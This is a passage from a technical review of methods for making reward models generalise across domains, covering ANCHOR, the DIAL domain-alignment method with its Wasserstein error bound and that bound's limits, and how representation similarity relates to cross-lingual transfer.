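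Some of their other results do support a role for drift. They froze the representations of reward models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to each using true HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the classifier was right on 60.0% of pairs with ANCHOR's representations and 55.1% with the ordinary student's, so the anchored model had kept more information useful for the new dataset. Limiting the fine-tuning in other ways, such as stopping early or penalising changes in the weights, also helped, but less consistently. Penalising weight changes did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but much worse on Anthropic's data.

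However, preserving more of the base model's representations didn't always improve accuracy. Le and colleagues tried three values of the penalty weight λ (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001), and the smallest was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons. An even smaller value might work better. Based on Christian and colleagues' results, a penalty that preserves the base model's representations probably also preserves their biases, but Le and colleagues measured only accuracy.

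### Moving two domains together

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses labelled pairs from the source and unlabelled text from the target to train the reward model to represent the two in the same way.

The model has two output heads on a shared base, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The reward head is the usual single vector that turns a representation into a score. The critic head is a small neural network whose output helps to measure the Wasserstein distance between the source and target representations. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If the source points lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the target points at 3 and 4, each point has to move 3 units, so the distance is 3. KL divergence would be infinite or undefined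 here because the two sets don't overlap.

A mathematical result makes the distance possible to estimate with a network:

W = max over d of [average of d(source) − average of d(target)]

where d can be any function whose output changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance between its inputs. The critic plays the part of d, with a penalty to keep its slope near 1. Each round of training then has three parts:

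1. Train the critic to make the difference between its average source and target outputs as large as possible.
2. Adjust the language model to make that difference small, with the critic held fixed.
3. Train the reward head and the language model on the labelled source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Without the third part, the model could satisfy the second by giving every text the same representation. The distance would then be zero, but the reward head could no longer tell good source answers from bad ones.

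Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings. The table compares it with a reward model trained on the source labels alone and one trained on target labels. The first three rows give pairwise accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human marks.

| Setting | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
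| Ten labelled examples → full safety dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Parts of student essays → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The cross-lingual data consists of questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, which Wu and Choudhury machine-translated into the three target languages. DIAL closed the whole gap between the English-trained model and the same-language ones without using any target-language labels. The gain was largest where English labels alone had worked badly. On the Chinese simple explanations, the English-trained model already matched the same-language one at 68%, and DIAL scored 67%.

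That gap differs from Hong and colleagues' result, in which English-trained models of 3 billion parameters beat same-language ones. The base model is a likely reason, since the smaller Gemma model probably knows less Korean and Thai than the Llama and Qwen models Hong and colleagues used.

DIAL helped least with essays, closing about 14% of the gap to the model trained on target labels. A simpler method that added ordinary text prediction on the preferred source answers did slightly better (0.562). Aligned representations perhaps helped little because judging whether one paragraph states a thesis well is too different from judging a whole essay.

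Training on target text alone did not produce these gains. Wu and Choudhury tested a reward model that also learned to predict the next word of the unlabelled target text. It averaged about 61.7% across the nine cross-lingual tests, slightly below the model that saw only English. *GRAM* (2025) reports a more positive result for unlabelled data when the target also has a few labels. Its reward models all learned from the same 5,000 labelled summaries, but one had first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries and another on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of other kinds. The first judged summaries better. As in Christian and colleagues' experiments, the same labels led to different reward models because the models started from different representations.

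Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL with a policy's changing answers as the target domain. After each round of PPO, they sampled new answers from the policy and aligned the reward model with them, so that its scores stayed useful. The policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained against a fixed reward model. The task had only 227 training prompts, each of which the policy should either answer or refuse.

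### What the error bound assumes

Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound on the reward model's error in the target domain. The error on a pair is σ(score of the worse answer − score of the better answer), which is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. Averaged over each domain,

target error ≤ source error + K·W / 2

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target texts, and K is the most the score can change per unit of distance. The factor of a half is the number of answers per pair, two, times the maximum slope of σ, a quarter.

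If the source error is 0.30, K is 1 and W is 0.2, the target error is at most 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If training reduces W to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.325. If W is 2, the limit is 1.30, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Shrinking all the scores towards zero reduces K, but it also pushes the source error towards 0.5.

The bound assumes that one true scoring function applies in both domains, which is reasonable for a legal answer and its Korean translation but not for Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. If a refusal is the better answer in one domain and the worse in the other, representing the two domains identically guarantees errors in one of them.

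One shared standard is still not enough, because W depends on where the texts lie and not on which of them are good. If training moves the good Korean answers onto the bad English ones and the bad Korean answers onto the good English ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the two sets of representations coincide and the distance is zero. If the reward model gives good English answers a score of 2 and bad ones −2, its error is σ(−4), or 0.018, on English pairs and σ(4), or 0.982, on Korean pairs, although the two errors should be equal when the distance is zero. The proof fails in such cases because it replaces the labelled pairs with the overall distribution of texts. To be valid, the bound needs a distance that matches better answers with better ones and worse with worse.

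This is the same problem as the scoring function r′, which agrees with a sensible reward model in English and reverses it in Korean. Unlabelled Korean text can't rule out r′ because it contains no information about which Korean answers are better. DIAL must get that information from the base model. If the base model already represents good Korean answers as closer to good English answers than to bad ones, matching them correctly is the smallest change that closes the distance between the languages. DIAL's success in three languages is therefore indirect evidence that the Gemma model already represented quality similarly across them.

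Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the risk and illustrate it with a toy task in which the model picks the odd one out of five foods. If every source example contains four fruits and a vegetable, and every target example four vegetables and a fruit, the model could align fruits with vegetables and learn the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong on every target example. With more varied odd items, DIAL reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for training on the source alone and 20% for guessing, though a person would find the task trivial.

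### Do more similar representations help or hurt?

DIAL improves transfer by making the source and target representations more alike. Hong and colleagues found the opposite association. Their reward models trained on Korean ended up with the most similar representations of five languages, but were also among the worst at judging other languages. These results conflict only if both studies measured the same kind of similarity.

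Hong and colleagues took one passage at a time and tested whether the vectors of its five translations pointed the same way. DIAL compares whole populations of texts, without using information about which text is a translation of which. A small example with two passages and vectors of length two shows how much the two measures can differ.

| | English vectors | Korean vectors | Largest singular value's share | Wasserstein distance |
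|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations swapped | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.5 (minimum) | 0 |
| Translations parallel but longer | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 1 (maximum) | 2 |

In the first row, DIAL's measure is at its best, but Hong and colleagues' measure shows no similarity. In the second row, the translations are as similar as possible by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the two populations are two units apart. Real models will rarely be this extreme, and the two measures probably usually move together, but one can change without the other.

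The text also differs. Hong and colleagues used reading-comprehension passages, which are not answers, good or bad. DIAL trains on answers, and its source loss directly penalises the model for failing to distinguish good English answers from bad ones. In a two-dimensional map of the representations for the Korean legal questions, Wu and Choudhury found that training with DIAL brought good Korean answers near good English ones and bad near bad, while training on source labels alone left good and bad Korean answers mixed. Such maps distort distances, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

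DIAL's gains also show that the model's representations of different languages differ by more than a fixed offset. Removing such an offset would make the English and Korean representations more alike without changing any rankings. Since DIAL raised accuracy on Korean pairs by up to eight points, the English-trained model must have represented the difference between good and bad answers somewhat differently in the two languages.

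Hong and colleagues' advice to preserve the base model's representations fits ANCHOR better than DIAL. ANCHOR's best setting allowed moderate drift, but DIAL requires some drift by design. DIAL was tested only on the target language it was aligned with, so a reward model aligned with Korean might have become worse at judging English or Thai without the tests showing it. Applying both measures to the same reward models would show whether they correlate in practice.
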